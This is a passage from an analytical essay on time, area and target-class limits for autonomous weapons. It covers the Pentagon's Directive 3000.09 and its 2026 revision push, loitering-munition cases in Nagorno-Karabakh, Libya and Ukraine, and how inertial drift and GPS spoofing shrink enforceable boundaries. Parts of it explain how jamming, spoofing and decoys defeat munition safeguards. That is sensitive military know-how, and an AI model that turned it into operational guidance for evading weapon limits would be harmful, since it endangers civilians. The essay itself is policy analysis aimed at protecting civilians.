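| Limit | Quantity it reduces | Fault that defeats it |
|---|---|---|
| Engagement area | Rate of attacks, by reducing the objects within reach | Wrong position, or a mistyped boundary |
| Time window | Time for which a weapon can attack without human control | Stopped clock, leaving only the battery or fuel as a limit |
| Target class | Rate of attacks on wrong objects | Faulty classifier, or a good decoy |
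| Engagement count | Total number of attacks | None for a single warhead, but a large launch raises the total |

This is a reason to set several limits that depend on different parts. If the classifier fails, the time limit and the geographic boundary still contain the damage. If a software error skips all the checks, only the size of the warhead and the energy on board limit the damage.

Self-destruction also matters to the formula because it can enforce $w$. A munition that destroys itself when the window closes cannot attack afterwards, even if its targeting software would have kept searching, provided the self-destruct timer does not depend on the same clock as that software. The directive does not mention self-destruction, so it omits one of the few ways to stop a munition that no longer responds to its operator.

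The directive does apply Scharre's idea to supervised weapons. It defines an operator-supervised autonomous weapon as one whose operator can intervene and end an engagement "before unacceptable levels of damage occur". The 2012 text exempted such weapons from senior review only if they defended a crewed platform or a staffed installation. Scharre explains that this condition meant people were close enough to shut down a malfunctioning weapon by hand. The 2023 text also exempts networked weapons with nobody nearby, so $\tau$ now depends much more on a communication link.

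### Testing and senior review

The testing rules apply to both autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons, regardless of how the department buys them. Testers must look for unexpected behaviour and try the weapon against an opponent who adapts. After the first operational tests, any change to the system requires further testing to confirm that its safety features still work. The weapon's owners must also monitor for changes in its design or surroundings that call for more testing.

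Before a weapon is fielded, tests must show that its operators can have it reprogrammed quickly enough to correct unintended behaviour. This requirement is in tension with the others. Rapid updates help when an enemy introduces a new decoy, but an updated classifier is to some extent untested, and a programme that updates its software every week will struggle to run thousands of trials on each version.

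Besides testing, most new autonomous weapons need the approval of three senior officials before formal development and again before fielding. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both reviews. The third official is the under secretary for research and engineering at the first review and the under secretary for acquisition at the second. According to Breaking Defense, Michael Horowitz, the Pentagon official responsible for the 2023 revision, told reporters that the directive does not cover early science and technology work.

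Four kinds of weapon escape senior review:

- semi-autonomous weapons with no autonomous mode
- operator-supervised weapons that defend crewed platforms or installations with personnel against sudden or massed attacks, and attack only equipment
- operator-supervised weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles or vessels, and attack only equipment
- weapons that use non-lethal, non-kinetic force, such as some kinds of electronic attack, against equipment

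A munition sent to find any tank in a valley fits none of these exemptions. A weapon like Brimstone would also need review if the United States developed it today, because it has an autonomous mode, even if crews nearly always guided it with a laser. The exemption for defending uncrewed vehicles is looser because, as Scharre points out, it lacks the condition about sudden or massed attacks. On a generous reading, a supervised loitering munition that hunts missile launchers along a coast could count as defending a drone boat offshore.

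The easier way to avoid review is to class a munition as semi-autonomous, which requires an operator to select the individual targets or the "specific target group", such as one tank formation. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, published in July 2026, describes a case in which a brigade launches a swarm of drones at a tank formation that reconnaissance spotted twenty minutes earlier, and the tanks scatter before the drones arrive. The definition does not settle whether the drones may then search the area for tanks that supposedly belonged to the formation.

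They probably should not count as semi-autonomous by then. At 30 km/h, a tank can travel 10 km in twenty minutes, so the tanks could be anywhere in a circle of about 314 square kilometres. A munition that searches such a circle for tanks does the same job as LOCAAS, with the same risk of finding something else. The operator's original selection gives it little more than a place to start searching.

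Classification can also depend on how troops use a weapon. Just Security cites Altius drones, from the American company Anduril. The drones can recognize and track targets by themselves, but their operators reportedly still decide whether each attack goes ahead, so a weapon that could be autonomous functions as a semi-autonomous one. If a unit changed that procedure, the drone's legal category would change even though its hardware stayed the same. The directive forbids commanders to make such a change without specific approval.

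The deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior review when a military need is urgent. In 2012 all three reviewing officials had to request a waiver together, but now any one of them may do so. The 2012 text also expressly excluded the legal review from the waiver. The 2023 clause has no such exception, although another paragraph still requires the armed services to conduct legal reviews. A waiver removes the senior check on the time and area limits, but not the requirement for the limits themselves.

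There is hardly any public evidence of how well senior review works. A Pentagon spokesperson said in 2019 that no weapon had yet been required to undergo it, according to Human Rights Watch, and an official at a 2023 briefing declined to discuss individual weapons. Outsiders cannot tell whether the department had developed nothing that needed review or whether programmes had designed their weapons to stay within the exemptions.

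KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) describes a Government Accountability Office survey, published in October 2026, of officials from 10 of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects, including weapons. Four officials said their project's requirements were not aligned with the department's principles for responsible AI, and three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their system after deployment. The office that manages education on the principles had filled only three of its ten authorized posts by February. The survey concerned a 2021 memo, and some projects were at an early stage, so it does not show a breach of Directive 3000.09, though the directive also relies on monitoring after fielding.

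### The argument over flexibility

The central requirement in both versions is that weapons allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Human Rights Watch complains that neither version states which level is appropriate or who decides. It also criticizes the waiver, the secrecy of the reviews and the lack of an outright prohibition. It wants a ban on autonomous weapons that target people and on any that operate without meaningful human control.

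Michael Klare, an arms control writer, argues in *Pentagon Seeks to Facilitate Autonomous Weapons Deployment* (2023) that the Pentagon designed the 2023 revision to help it bring autonomous weapons into service. Clearer procedures can have that effect, since a programme office that knows whom to ask for approval will get it sooner. They can also stop a weapon from going unreviewed. Unlike the 2012 text, the 2023 text requires programmes to document any decision that a weapon is exempt.

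Horowitz called the revision "not a major policy change" and agreed that the directive prohibits no particular weapon, Breaking Defense (2023) reported. He said it sets requirements that weapons must meet. The United States had defended the flexible standard in a 2016 statement at the United Nations. According to Just Security's summary, the statement said that the right amount of human judgment varies with the weapon's function, the time available, the surroundings and the ways the weapon might fail.

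That defence is fairly strong for time and area limits. Brimstone searches for seconds and Harpy can wait for nine hours, so a single maximum duration would either be too long to restrict Brimstone or too short for Harpy to be useful. A fixed cap on area alone would also often be too strict or too lax, because the risk of attacking a false target also depends on the traffic in the area and on the classifier.

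The argument does not justify omitting every numerical limit, though. The department could let commanders choose any area and time window but require them to estimate the chance of attacking a false target and keep it below a ceiling. It could also publish the ceiling without revealing how any particular weapon works. Human Rights Watch's complaint about secrecy is strongest here, because a rule that depends on context works only if people apply it well, and nobody outside the department can see how they apply it.

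### The changes of 2026

In April 2026 the Pentagon approved a new version of its doctrine on joint targeting, the procedures American forces use to decide what to attack. It did not publish the document, but Bloomberg saw it, and NDTV carried Bloomberg's report in June. A new chapter on the future describes a future move from systems in which a person initiates actions to "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". It adds that the speed of war and adversaries' progress "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems".

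The same document warns against relying too much on AI without human oversight, and it keeps commanders responsible for the priorities, effects and timing of attacks in their area. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that the department's AI does not select or strike targets autonomously and that a human is always in the loop for critical decisions. This is compatible with the chapter if the official was describing current practice and the chapter a possible future. In the formula above, monitoring would be a weaker safeguard than initiating, because a person who has to start each attack limits a fault to one attack at a time, while a person who monitors has to notice the fault first.

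On 5 June 2026 President Trump ordered an update to Directive 3000.09. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave the defense secretary 90 days, until 3 September, to issue it and required a review every year after that. The update must fit the memorandum's general policy, which includes "eliminating unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment" of AI and requires military AI to be reliable, robust, steerable and controllable.

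The memorandum does not mention time windows or engagement areas, so it neither protects the clause nor orders its removal. It defines *controllability* as the ability to monitor a system and take corrective action, which assumes an operator with a working radio link. A munition that has lost its link is no longer controllable in this sense, and preset limits are then the main constraint on it. An update based only on controllability could therefore fail to address the situation in which the time and area clause matters most.

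A week later Senator Ruben Gallego wrote to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth about the risks of a hurried revision. Gallego (2026) listed the existing safeguards he wanted to preserve, among them that weapons are "geographically delimited in use" and allow termination. He asked how the new text would prevent attacks on American troops and on civilians in countries that host them. He also worried that an enemy might manipulate a poorly tested weapon into such an attack so that the United States would lose its bases or overflight rights. An enemy might do this with decoys or false navigation signals, and a small engagement area would leave fewer places to use them.

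The update was still pending on 24 July, when Just Security urged the Pentagon to clarify the directive's definitions and leave the rest largely unchanged. The September deadline passed, and no new directive had been made public by 2 December 2026. One may still exist, since the April doctrine stayed out of public view for about two months. The January 2023 directive remains the latest public text and still contains the time and area clause. Department rules allow it to remain in force for up to ten years if nothing replaces it.

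On 30 September Hegseth announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command to bring the military's scattered drone programmes under one headquarters. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that the command is due to reach initial operational capability by 1 October 2027. Its approved mission includes building uncrewed weapons cheaply and in large numbers, so the number of engagements, which the directive omits, is likely to become more important.

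## 2016 to 2026: loitering munitions in combat

The Pentagon publishes very little about how its limits work in practice, so most public evidence on limits in combat comes from other countries' wars. *Loitering Munitions and Unpredictability* (Bode and Watts, 2023) examines the fighting in Nagorno-Karabakh, Libya and Ukraine, where armies used loitering munitions in growing numbers.

A loitering munition searches for much longer than a missile like Brimstone, so more traffic passes its sensor. But the long flight also gives an operator with a video link time to look at the target and call off the attack.

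An example shows how far calling off attacks can make up for the longer search. Suppose a road brings 100 vehicles an hour past the sensor, none of them a real target, and the classifier wrongly accepts 1 in 100. An operator checks every target the software proposes and rejects nine out of ten of the wrong ones. (All these figures are invented.)

| Time spent searching | Vehicles that pass | Chance of a false-target attack, no operator | Chance with an operator checking |
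|---|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | About 2 | 1.7% | 0.2% |
| 15 minutes | 25 | 22% | 2.5% |
| 40 minutes | 67 | 49% | 6.4% |
| 9 hours | 900 | Over 99.9% | 59% |

On the shorter flights, the operator reduces the risk roughly eightfold or tenfold. Over nine hours, the software proposes about nine wrong targets, and the operator will probably let at least one through. The example also assumes that operators are more reliable than they may be in combat. Bode and Watts worry that crews close to the front have little time to question a target the software suggests and may just trust it. If jamming cuts the link and the munition attacks anyway, the operator does not reduce the risk at all.

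### Four systems compared

Harop, Switchblade, Lancet and Kargu-2 are among the better-documented loitering munitions. The table uses figures and descriptions that Bode and Watts collected, most of which originally came from the manufacturers.

| System | Longest flight | Range | Who approves the attack | Target recognition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harop (Israel) | 9 hours | 200 km | Operator picks the target on video | Homes in on radar signals; camera for the operator |
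| Switchblade 300 (United States) | 15 minutes | 10 km | Operator must confirm the target | Object-recognition software; follows a target once the operator has marked it |
| Lancet-3 (Russia) | 40 minutes | 40 km | Operator can inspect the target on video | Maker claims it can locate a target by itself |
| Kargu-2 (Turkey) | 30 minutes | 10 km | Operator, according to the maker since 2021 | "Automatic Target Recognition System", without published details |

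The ranges and flight times are outer limits that the makers built in, but they are wide. A range of 10 km covers a circle of about 314 square kilometres. The Harop's range of 200 km covers more than 125,000 square kilometres, slightly less than the area of Greece.

A crew can choose a much smaller area. Israel Aerospace Industries, which makes the Harop, says that the ground station programs it before launch to fly to a "holding area", where it circles until needed. An operator then directs it to the target area, selects a target on the video, and can abort the dive and try again. The holding area restricts where the Harop waits but not where it attacks, so it is not an engagement area in the strict sense.

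AeroVironment, which makes the Switchblade, says its munitions need "positive target confirmation" before a strike. Its chief executive has suggested that a later version of the larger Switchblade 600 might select targets with minimal human support. The technology journalist David Hambling expects an operator might then do little more than confirm a target the munition has found, which takes only brief radio contact. That would make the weapon harder to jam, but the operator would see less of what surrounds the target.

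Some of these claims can be checked against independent videos and wreckage, which show what a munition hit and which parts it carried. But this evidence rarely shows the most important thing, who or what chose the target, because a Lancet that a pilot steered onto a howitzer looks the same from outside as one that found the howitzer by itself. Oryx, a group that counts equipment losses from photographs and videos, found that Lancets hit their targets with varying accuracy and seemed designed mainly for stationary ones. In several Russian videos, soldiers run away seconds before the impact, so they evidently saw or heard the Lancet coming.

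### What Bode and Watts catalogued

Bode and Watts based their study partly on their own catalogue (Watts and Bode), which covers 24 loitering munitions from companies in ten countries. Eight of the 24 are Israeli and four are American. By 2023, at least 16 states had acquired munitions on the list. Bode and Watts wanted to include established producers, newer ones such as Turkey, and systems that armies had used in combat. They also included some that never entered service, such as Britain's Fire Shadow, because a cancelled design still shows what its makers were trying to build.

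The catalogue describes human control in words instead of giving it a score or a code. Each entry explains to what extent the munition can attack and fly by itself, and what the operator does in targeting. This avoids assigning a category such as "supervised" on the basis of a vague brochure, but it means nobody can calculate from the catalogue whether human control has declined, or by how much.

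Their main findings were:

- All 24 appear to have at least some automated navigation.
- Makers advertise most of them as requiring a person to approve the attack, and a majority as having an abort function.
- At least eight reportedly have some form of target or object recognition software.
- Fourteen can carry a fragmentation warhead designed for attacks on people.

The list of eight includes the Kargu-2 and both Switchblades but not the Lancet-3, although the Lancet-3's maker calls it "capable of autonomously locating and striking a given target". Eight is therefore probably too low if makers' claims about their products are true, but it may be too high if those claims are false.

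Bode and Watts acknowledge that public information about these weapons is limited and not always reliable. Makers sometimes play up autonomy to attract buyers and play it down when the United Nations is paying attention. Some governments publish almost nothing. Taiwan, for instance, rarely releases technical details of its drones. Even an accurate description of a munition would not reveal the rules of engagement under which a crew used it. Anews reported in November 2026 that public information still does not always establish how far people were involved in a particular attack.

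They conclude that many of these munitions have a "latent" ability to find and attack targets without approval, and that automation already appears to have reduced the quality of human control. The evidence for the latent ability is fairly good, but the evidence for reduced control is weaker because they could rarely establish who approved a given attack. They also treat a munition's range as a sign of the area in which people could become targets. That is right as a worst case, but a crew that sets a small engagement area exposes far fewer people than the range suggests.

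The catalogue has no heading for the area or time window that crews set, or for what happens when a munition finds no target. The second omission is a serious gap in the public record on all four systems in the table. Bode and Watts do report that Harpy breaks off its dive and goes back to circling if the radar switches off, but this only postpones the problem until the fuel runs out.

Despite these gaps, they recommend that states limit how long and over what area such weapons are used, and keep autonomous ones out of populated areas. The case for those limits doesn't depend on proving that control has declined.

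### Nagorno-Karabakh in 2016 and 2020

In April 2016, during fighting between Armenia and Azerbaijan over Nagorno-Karabakh, an Azerbaijani Harop hit a bus and killed seven Armenian military volunteers, according to Armenia's defence ministry. Bode and Watts suggest that loitering munitions may have first been used in combat during this fighting.

A person probably chose the bus, although the attack often comes up in debates about "killer robots". The Harop can home in on radar signals on its own, but a bus does not transmit any, so the crew most likely picked it out on the video. If so, the passengers died because they were in the vehicle an operator meant to hit. Bode and Watts give no engagement area or time window for the attack, so we cannot tell from their account whether either limit held.

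Azerbaijan used loitering munitions on a larger scale in the war of September to November 2020. It had acquired an estimated 50 Harops, 80 smaller Orbiter 1Ks and 100 SkyStrikers, all of Israeli design. It reportedly also converted old Antonov An-2 biplanes to fly by remote control and sent them towards Armenian air defences as bait. When the Armenian crews turned on their radars to track the biplanes, Harops homed in on the signals.

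The trick led crews to switch on radars they might otherwise have kept off. As with Harpy, attacking radars posed the least risk to civilians. Azerbaijan seems to have concentrated on radars and missile launchers at first. Later in the war it used loitering munitions against artillery positions, armour, supply lines and soldiers in assembly areas. A supply truck is much harder than a radar to tell apart from a civilian vehicle, so protecting civilians came to depend more on the operator watching the video.

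Elbit Systems, which makes the SkyStriker, describes it as "fully autonomous" but also says that it strikes targets an operator has designated. According to the company, the operator can abort until two seconds before impact. This can protect someone who walks into view, as long as the link works and the operator is still watching.

Nobody has established how many people loitering munitions killed in the war. About 4,000 Armenian soldiers died, and drones and loitering munitions probably killed some of them. Analysts counted destroyed tanks, guns and trucks from published footage, but their counts do not show which type of loitering munition made each strike. The fighting reached populated areas, but Bode and Watts could not establish whether loitering munitions were used there. The record therefore does not show whether the munitions harmed anyone outside the limits their crews had set.

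### Kargu-2 in Libya

The Kargu-2 is a 7 kg quadcopter that carries an explosive charge. In March 2020, the Turkish-backed forces of Libya's Government of National Accord were pursuing the retreating troops of the rival commander Khalifa Haftar. The UN report delivered with *Letter dated 8 March 2021 from the Panel of Experts on Libya* (2021) included a paragraph on the pursuit that newspapers around the world reported on.

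ICRC's *Libya, The Use of Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* reprints the passage, in which the panel states that uncrewed combat aircraft "or the lethal autonomous weapons systems such as the STM Kargu-2", together with other loitering munitions, hunted down supply convoys and retreating soldiers. The panel wrote that the autonomous systems were programmed to attack without a data connection to an operator, which it called a "fire, forget and find" capability.

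The passage does not establish that this was the first autonomous attack on people, although much of the press coverage presented it that way. Because the panel wrote "or", its sentence would still be true if remotely piloted aircraft had done all the damage. The phrase "programmed to attack" describes how the munitions were set up, not whether any of them found and struck a target by itself. Lieber Institute's *The Kargu-2 Autonomous Attack Drone* (2021) notes that the panel does not say for certain that such systems killed anyone. Commentary reprinted by the ICRC mentions a second paragraph, which reports "significant casualties" among Haftar's forces, but the panel attributed the harassment of those forces to both kinds of weapon together. Brookings' *Loitering munitions preview the autonomous future of warfare* concludes that it is hard to say whether a machine made the decision to kill.

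Shephard Media's *Turkish drone maker denies autonomous strike capability* reported that STM, the Turkish maker of the Kargu-2, denied that the drone could attack autonomously. Its chief executive said that the drone could not select a target and attack unless an operator pushed a button. But in a 2018 promotional video, STM had called the Kargu an "autonomous rotary wing attack drone". The video appeared to show the drone identifying a parked pick-up truck, which it then struck. After the UN report, STM used the word "autonomous" only for navigation. Bode and Watts think that the company changed its description of the drone without changing the drone itself.

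The old advertising is weaker evidence than it looks, though. The same video advertised that the drone could "autonomously fire-and-forget through entry of the target coordinates", but a munition that flies to coordinates entered by a person has not chosen its own target.

The Kargu-2 could probably attack without a link to its operator, but nobody has shown publicly that it did so in Libya. The panel's passage gives no engagement area, time window or target class. The attackers evidently meant to hit the people it mentions, who were convoy crews and retreating fighters. The law usually permits attacks on retreating soldiers, but not on those who surrender or are too badly wounded to fight. Nothing in the passage suggests that the Kargu-2 could recognize either group.

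### Ukraine in 2022

Both sides have used loitering munitions far more in Ukraine than in the earlier wars. The United States announced in July 2022 that it would supply Ukraine with 700 small Switchblade 300s and ten larger Switchblade 600s. Russia used the Lancet-3 and the KUB, which is from the same maker, has a range of 40 km and can fly for 30 minutes.

In March 2022 a KUB came down on a tall building in Podil, in central Kyiv, and set the roof on fire. Ukrainian officials said it carried a kilogram of explosives with metal ball bearings. The maker says crews can guide the KUB with coordinates or an image. Bode and Watts take the image option to mean that it can search for matching objects. Coordinates alone would specify a location but not a class of target.

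Public evidence doesn't establish why the KUB reached Podil. The Russian crew may have aimed it at the area, which is full of churches, museums and apartment buildings, or jamming or a fault may have brought it there, which would mean the limit on area had failed.

Bode and Watts report that Lancets have also appeared in populated areas. In July 2022 a source told the Russian state news agency RIA Novosti that Lancets were attacking Ukrainian troops in open fortifications, forest plantations and houses. A classifier can recognize a house but not who is inside, so the crew has to learn who is there from other sources.

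The Shahed-136, the Iranian-designed drone that Russia launches at Ukrainian cities, flies to the stored coordinates of a fixed target without waiting over an area, so Bode and Watts do not count it as a loitering munition. When a Shahed attack on an apartment building in Kyiv killed three people in October 2022, people had set the coordinates beforehand.

### Locking on to a target

Jamming soon cut the links between operators and their drones. Many Ukrainian drones now have a *target lock*: a person selects a target on the video, and software then steers the drone into it even if the link fails. The Decoder's *Ukraine captures a Russian position using only drones and ground robots* summarizes a CSIS study based on dozens of interviews with Ukrainian soldiers and manufacturers. The study found that target lock raises the hit rate of small attack drones from 10–20% to 70–80%, so a crew needs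 one or two drones per target instead of eight or nine.

The Vietnamese article *Ukraine nâng cấp UAV AI, tự khoá mục tiêu* from VTC News describes one such attack near the border village of Borysivka. Two crews had already lost drones to jamming while attacking a warehouse where they suspected Russian drone operators were hiding. A third crew used a quadcopter called Bumblebee. The crew's navigator compared the video with a digital map and confirmed the building, and the pilot locked the target and handed control to the software. The drone lost contact as it dived but still hit the outer wall. Nobody knows whether anyone inside was hurt.

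A drone like this is semi-autonomous under the American directive, because a person selected the individual target. The engagement area is in effect one building, and the time between lock and impact is short. But after the link was lost, the crew could not have called off the attack if a civilian had come out of the door.

The link also tends to fail near the end of an attack, the worst time to lose the ability to abort. Dmytro Zhluktenko, a former drone operator who analyses lessons learned for a Ukrainian drone regiment, explained that steep dives can break a drone's connection to the Starlink satellites, according to Dnes.bg's *Украинските дронове вече сами довеждат атаката до край след загуба на сигнал*. So even without jamming, an operator may lose control when the video would show the surroundings best.

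Ukraine gave its drones more autonomy in Operation Spider's Web in June 2025, when it hid them in trucks near Russian airbases and attacked the aircraft parked there. Dnes.bg relays Ukraine's account that drones that lost their signal continued along a planned route, and that their warheads armed or fired automatically when they detected their targets. The planned route limited where the drones could attack, and the target class was aircraft on a military base, where few civilians are likely to be. Ukraine claims that the operation hit 41 aircraft, but that figure covers all the drones and does not show how well those that lost their signal kept to their limits.

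### Recognizing classes of target

Software that recognizes classes of object does part of the operator's job before any target is locked. CSIS found that recognition range in Ukraine had grown from 300 metres to an average of one kilometre in combat, and up to two in the best conditions. The models can identify tanks, artillery, other vehicles and infantry. Мартищенко, in *«Знайшов – уразив. Уже без оператора»*, a Radio Svoboda report on how Ukrainian forces use AI, quotes a similar description of software that can spot a target a kilometre away, which the operator may not be able to see, and put a small square around it.

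A longer recognition range helps the operator, but it also means the classifier examines more objects. With the same camera angle, extending the range from 300 metres to one kilometre makes the ground in view about eleven times larger. A drone well inside its engagement area can then recognize a vehicle hundreds of metres outside it.

According to The Decoder, CSIS concluded that no systems on the Ukrainian battlefield found, selected and attacked targets entirely by themselves. But *Без оператора і без зв’язку* (Шподарева, 2026), a Ukrainian news article based on a *New Scientist* report, cites the drone developer Oleksandr Kokhanovskyi as saying that fully autonomous drones may have killed people in a test about two years earlier. Both could be true, since a single test is not regular use. However, a developer has an interest in being first, and the claim that anyone died is tentative.

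*Without GPS and constant communication*, a 2026 article from the Ukrainian news agency UNN, describes the closest thing to a set search area. An expert UNN interviewed says an operator guides the drone to the target's area, and the drone can then search for the target by itself if it loses contact. He expects operators to remain necessary because a drone sent 200 km on its own could go wrong on the way and endanger civilians or friendly troops.

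This keeps the autonomous part of the flight short but does not confine the drone to a set area. If the drone has five minutes of battery left when the operator gives up control and flies at 60 km/h, it can reach anything within 5 km, an area of almost 80 square kilometres. The expert describes a general procedure rather than an actual attack, and does not mention software that would stop the drone from attacking beyond a line on the map. None of these accounts from Ukraine documents a crew that drew a zone, confined autonomous attacks to it and checked afterwards whether the drones had stayed inside.

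### The strike in Zaporizhzhia in July 2026

In the most detailed public case of a drone that chose its own target, a small Russian drone exploded near a petrol station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia in July 2026 and killed three civilians, including Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old student. International Business Times' *Russian Drone Guided Entirely by AI Killed Three Ukrainians* reports that Ukrainian commanders, drone experts and forensic investigators believe the drone's operators sent it to the area around the station, where it selected a target by itself, most likely propane tanks that resembled objects in its training images.

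The investigators examined wreckage from this attack and others in the region. They found small commercial computers made by Nvidia and noticed that the drones had no communication antennas. *A Russian drone chose its own target and killed three* (Katola, 2026) adds that the software was unencrypted and that investigators could still read its object-recognition code.

This evidence is much better than the evidence for Libya. An explosion might destroy one antenna, but it is unlikely to remove every trace of one from several drones, and without an antenna no operator could have approved the attack or called it off. However, the investigators belong to one side in the war, and the drone's target is an inference, because a list of objects the software could recognize does not prove which one it recognized in this attack.

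If the investigators are right, the drone probably stayed within its limits. It reached the area it was sent to, attacked an object of a type it was trained to recognize, and could attack only once. Nobody has reported a time window, but the battery would have limited how long it could fly. The three people died inside the engagement area, close to an object in the target class. An enforced boundary or a more accurate classifier would not have saved them, because the danger came from sending a drone to look for fuel tanks beside a working petrol station. If its operators wanted it to hit the tanks, the strike may not count as an unintended engagement.

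An operator with a video link might have noticed the people and aborted the attack, but the unit that launched the drone had given up that option before takeoff.

Other Russian drones use similar parts. International Business Times mentions the V2U, which Ukrainian military intelligence says can select targets by itself. It navigates by comparing its camera's view with stored pictures of the terrain. Ukrainian air defence units intercepted an autonomous drone called MS001 in the Sumy region. Neither account gives the area or target class that the operators had set.

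### Munitions that came down without a target

The clearest evidence of failed flights comes from photographs, posted in March 2022, of several KUBs lying in Kyiv with their bodies recognizable and their warheads unexploded. Ukraine Weapons Tracker, an account that identifies weapons from such images, suggested on 14 March that the KUB had serious problems detonating, and posted further examples on 20 and 23 March. Bode and Watts think the munitions had either malfunctioned or come down because of Ukrainian jamming.

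Whatever brought them down, these munitions either had no self-destruct mechanism or had one that did not work in time. The photographs show that a munition with a fragmentation warhead can come down in a city street, where residents are likely to find it before a disposal team does. As with the CBU-105 in Yemen, nobody can calculate a failure rate from the photographs, because the number of KUBs Russia launched at Kyiv is unknown.

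There were similar finds in the other wars. Oryx recorded three SkyStrikers that crashed and were captured by the Armenian side in 2020, and a photograph from the same war appears to show an Orbiter 1K that had crashed or been disabled. A Polish Warmate loitering munition was photographed in Libya in April 2020. A Polish defence magazine thought it had probably been damaged before it could be used. Bode and Watts do not report whether these munitions had searched without finding a target, or whether their warheads were still live.

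Armies have their own reason to want self-destruction that works, because an enemy can study the munitions it captures. VTC News reports that Russian specialists took apart a damaged Bumblebee captured at the front and wrote two intelligence reports on its circuit boards and chips. Ukrainian investigators learned what they know about the Zaporizhzhia drone in much the same way. An enemy who can read the recognition code can work out which decoys will fool it. Self-neutralization would reduce the danger to whoever finds the munition, but it would leave the computer intact.

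## The 2010s to 2026: keeping and testing a boundary when navigation fails

A munition can keep to an area limit only as accurately as it knows its own position, and in Ukraine jamming affects satellite navigation as well as radio links.

### Lost signals, false signals and drift

A satellite receiver calculates its position from the arrival times of weak radio signals. *Jamming* drowns these signals in noise. The receiver stops giving a position, so the munition can detect that something is wrong. *Spoofing* imitates the signals, so the receiver reports a precise but false position. If the false position is 5 km east of the true one, the autopilot steers the munition to a point 5 km west of where it should be, and the boundary check still passes because it uses the false position.

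The same satellites supply the time, so a munition that sets its clock by them may also open its time window too early or close it too late. Designers can easily avoid this by using an ordinary quartz clock set before launch, which drifts by only about a second a day. No instrument that cheap can track position for hours. The time window is therefore likely to keep working when an attack on navigation defeats the area limit, and it still restricts the damage. At 200 km/h, a munition with ten minutes left in its window can travel only about 33 km before it has to stop attacking.

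Without satellite signals, a munition usually falls back on *inertial navigation*. Accelerometers measure changes in speed, gyroscopes measure changes in direction, and a computer adds these up from the last known position. The errors add up too. If an accelerometer reads too high by a constant amount $b$, the position error after a time $t$ is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}bt^2$$

With an illustrative $b$ of 0.001 m/s², about one ten-thousandth of gravity, the error is 1.8 metres after one minute, 180 metres after ten and 1.6 km after thirty. Gyroscope errors make it grow faster, because the computer's estimate of which way is down becomes wrong and it counts part of gravity as forward acceleration.

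Other errors grow in proportion to distance. If the heading is off by 0.57 degrees, the munition drifts 10 metres off course for every kilometre it flies. A *fix*, an independent measurement of position, resets the error. A munition without satellite signals can sometimes get a fix by matching terrain, as the Russian V2U does.

### The shrinking boundary

Suppose, as an invented example, that a munition's position error is at most 1% of the distance it has flown since its last fix. After 50 km it may be 500 metres off. If its permitted circle has a radius of 2 km and its computer places it 1.8 km from the centre, its true distance could be 2.3 km. To be sure of staying inside, the computer has to allow attacks only while the estimated position is within 1.5 km of the centre. For a circle of radius $R$ and a maximum error $e$, the usable share of the area is

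$$\left(1 - \frac{e}{R}\right)^2$$

| Distance since last fix | Largest error | Usable radius | Usable area |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 km | 0 | 2 km | 12.6 km² |
| 50 km | 500 m | 1.5 km | 7.1 km² |
| 100 km | 1 km | 1 km | 3.1 km² |
| 200 km | 2 km | 0 | 0 |

After 200 km the munition could be outside the circle even if its computer places it exactly at the centre. If it may attack only when it is certain to be inside, it cannot attack anywhere.

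Small areas lose the largest share to navigation error. A circle of 2 square kilometres has a radius of about 800 metres, so an error of 500 metres leaves only 0.28 square kilometres, about a seventh. In the search calculations, a small area was the simplest way to prevent attacks on false targets, but it only works with good navigation.

The margin also depends on whether the 1% is a maximum or a typical error. If 500 metres is the standard deviation in each direction, the total error will exceed 500 metres about 61% of the time. A margin that covers the error 95% of the time has to be 1.22 km, which reduces the usable area from 7.1 to 1.9 square kilometres. The munition also has to allow for error in estimating the target's distance, and this error can be large when the camera views the ground at a shallow angle.

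A margin protects only against errors whose size planners can limit, and the error from spoofing has no natural limit. The main defence is to compare independent sources of position. If the satellite position differs from the inertial one by more than drift could explain, the computer can reject the satellite position. A small or gradual falsification may still go undetected.

### Drones that strayed out of the war in Ukraine

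The best public evidence of navigation failure comes from long-range attack drones that have entered countries outside the war. Most were apparently Ukrainian drones sent to attack Russian oil ports on the Baltic. They probably flew towards fixed targets that people had chosen, so they were not autonomous munitions. No public account gives an engagement area for any of them, but an autonomous munition would need the same kind of navigation to stay inside one.

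On 23 March 2026 a Ukrainian drone crashed near Lake Lavysas in Lithuania. *The Baltic states respond to incidents involving Ukrainian drones* (2026), an analysis by the Polish research institute OSW, attributes the crash to probable Russian electronic warfare during an attack on the oil terminal at Primorsk. Two days later a drone detonated in the Krāslava region of Latvia, and another hit the chimney of the Auvere power station in Estonia, according to Military Times' *Ukrainian drones hit all three Baltic States* (2026). Nobody was injured at the power station, and it kept running.

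The head of Estonia's security service said at the time that the Auvere drone was Ukrainian. But according to Daily Baltic's *Probe finds no evidence of deliberate attack in Auvere drone incident* (2026), the prosecutor's office closed the formal investigation in October without establishing where the drone came from or exactly what had happened, because the collision and explosion had destroyed too much of it. Prosecutors found no grounds to believe it was a deliberate attack on Estonia, but they did not confirm that jamming or spoofing was the cause.

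Ordinary drift seems too small to explain the Auvere strike. Military Times notes that some of Ukraine's targets were up to 1,000 km from Ukrainian territory and that long flights magnify small navigation errors. At the 1% error in the invented example, a drone would be 10 km off after flying 1,000 km. Auvere is less than 50 km from the Russian port of Ust-Luga, which Ukraine was attacking that night. If the drone was meant for Ust-Luga and missed by close to 50 km, either its inertial navigation was much worse than in the example or false signals sent it off course.

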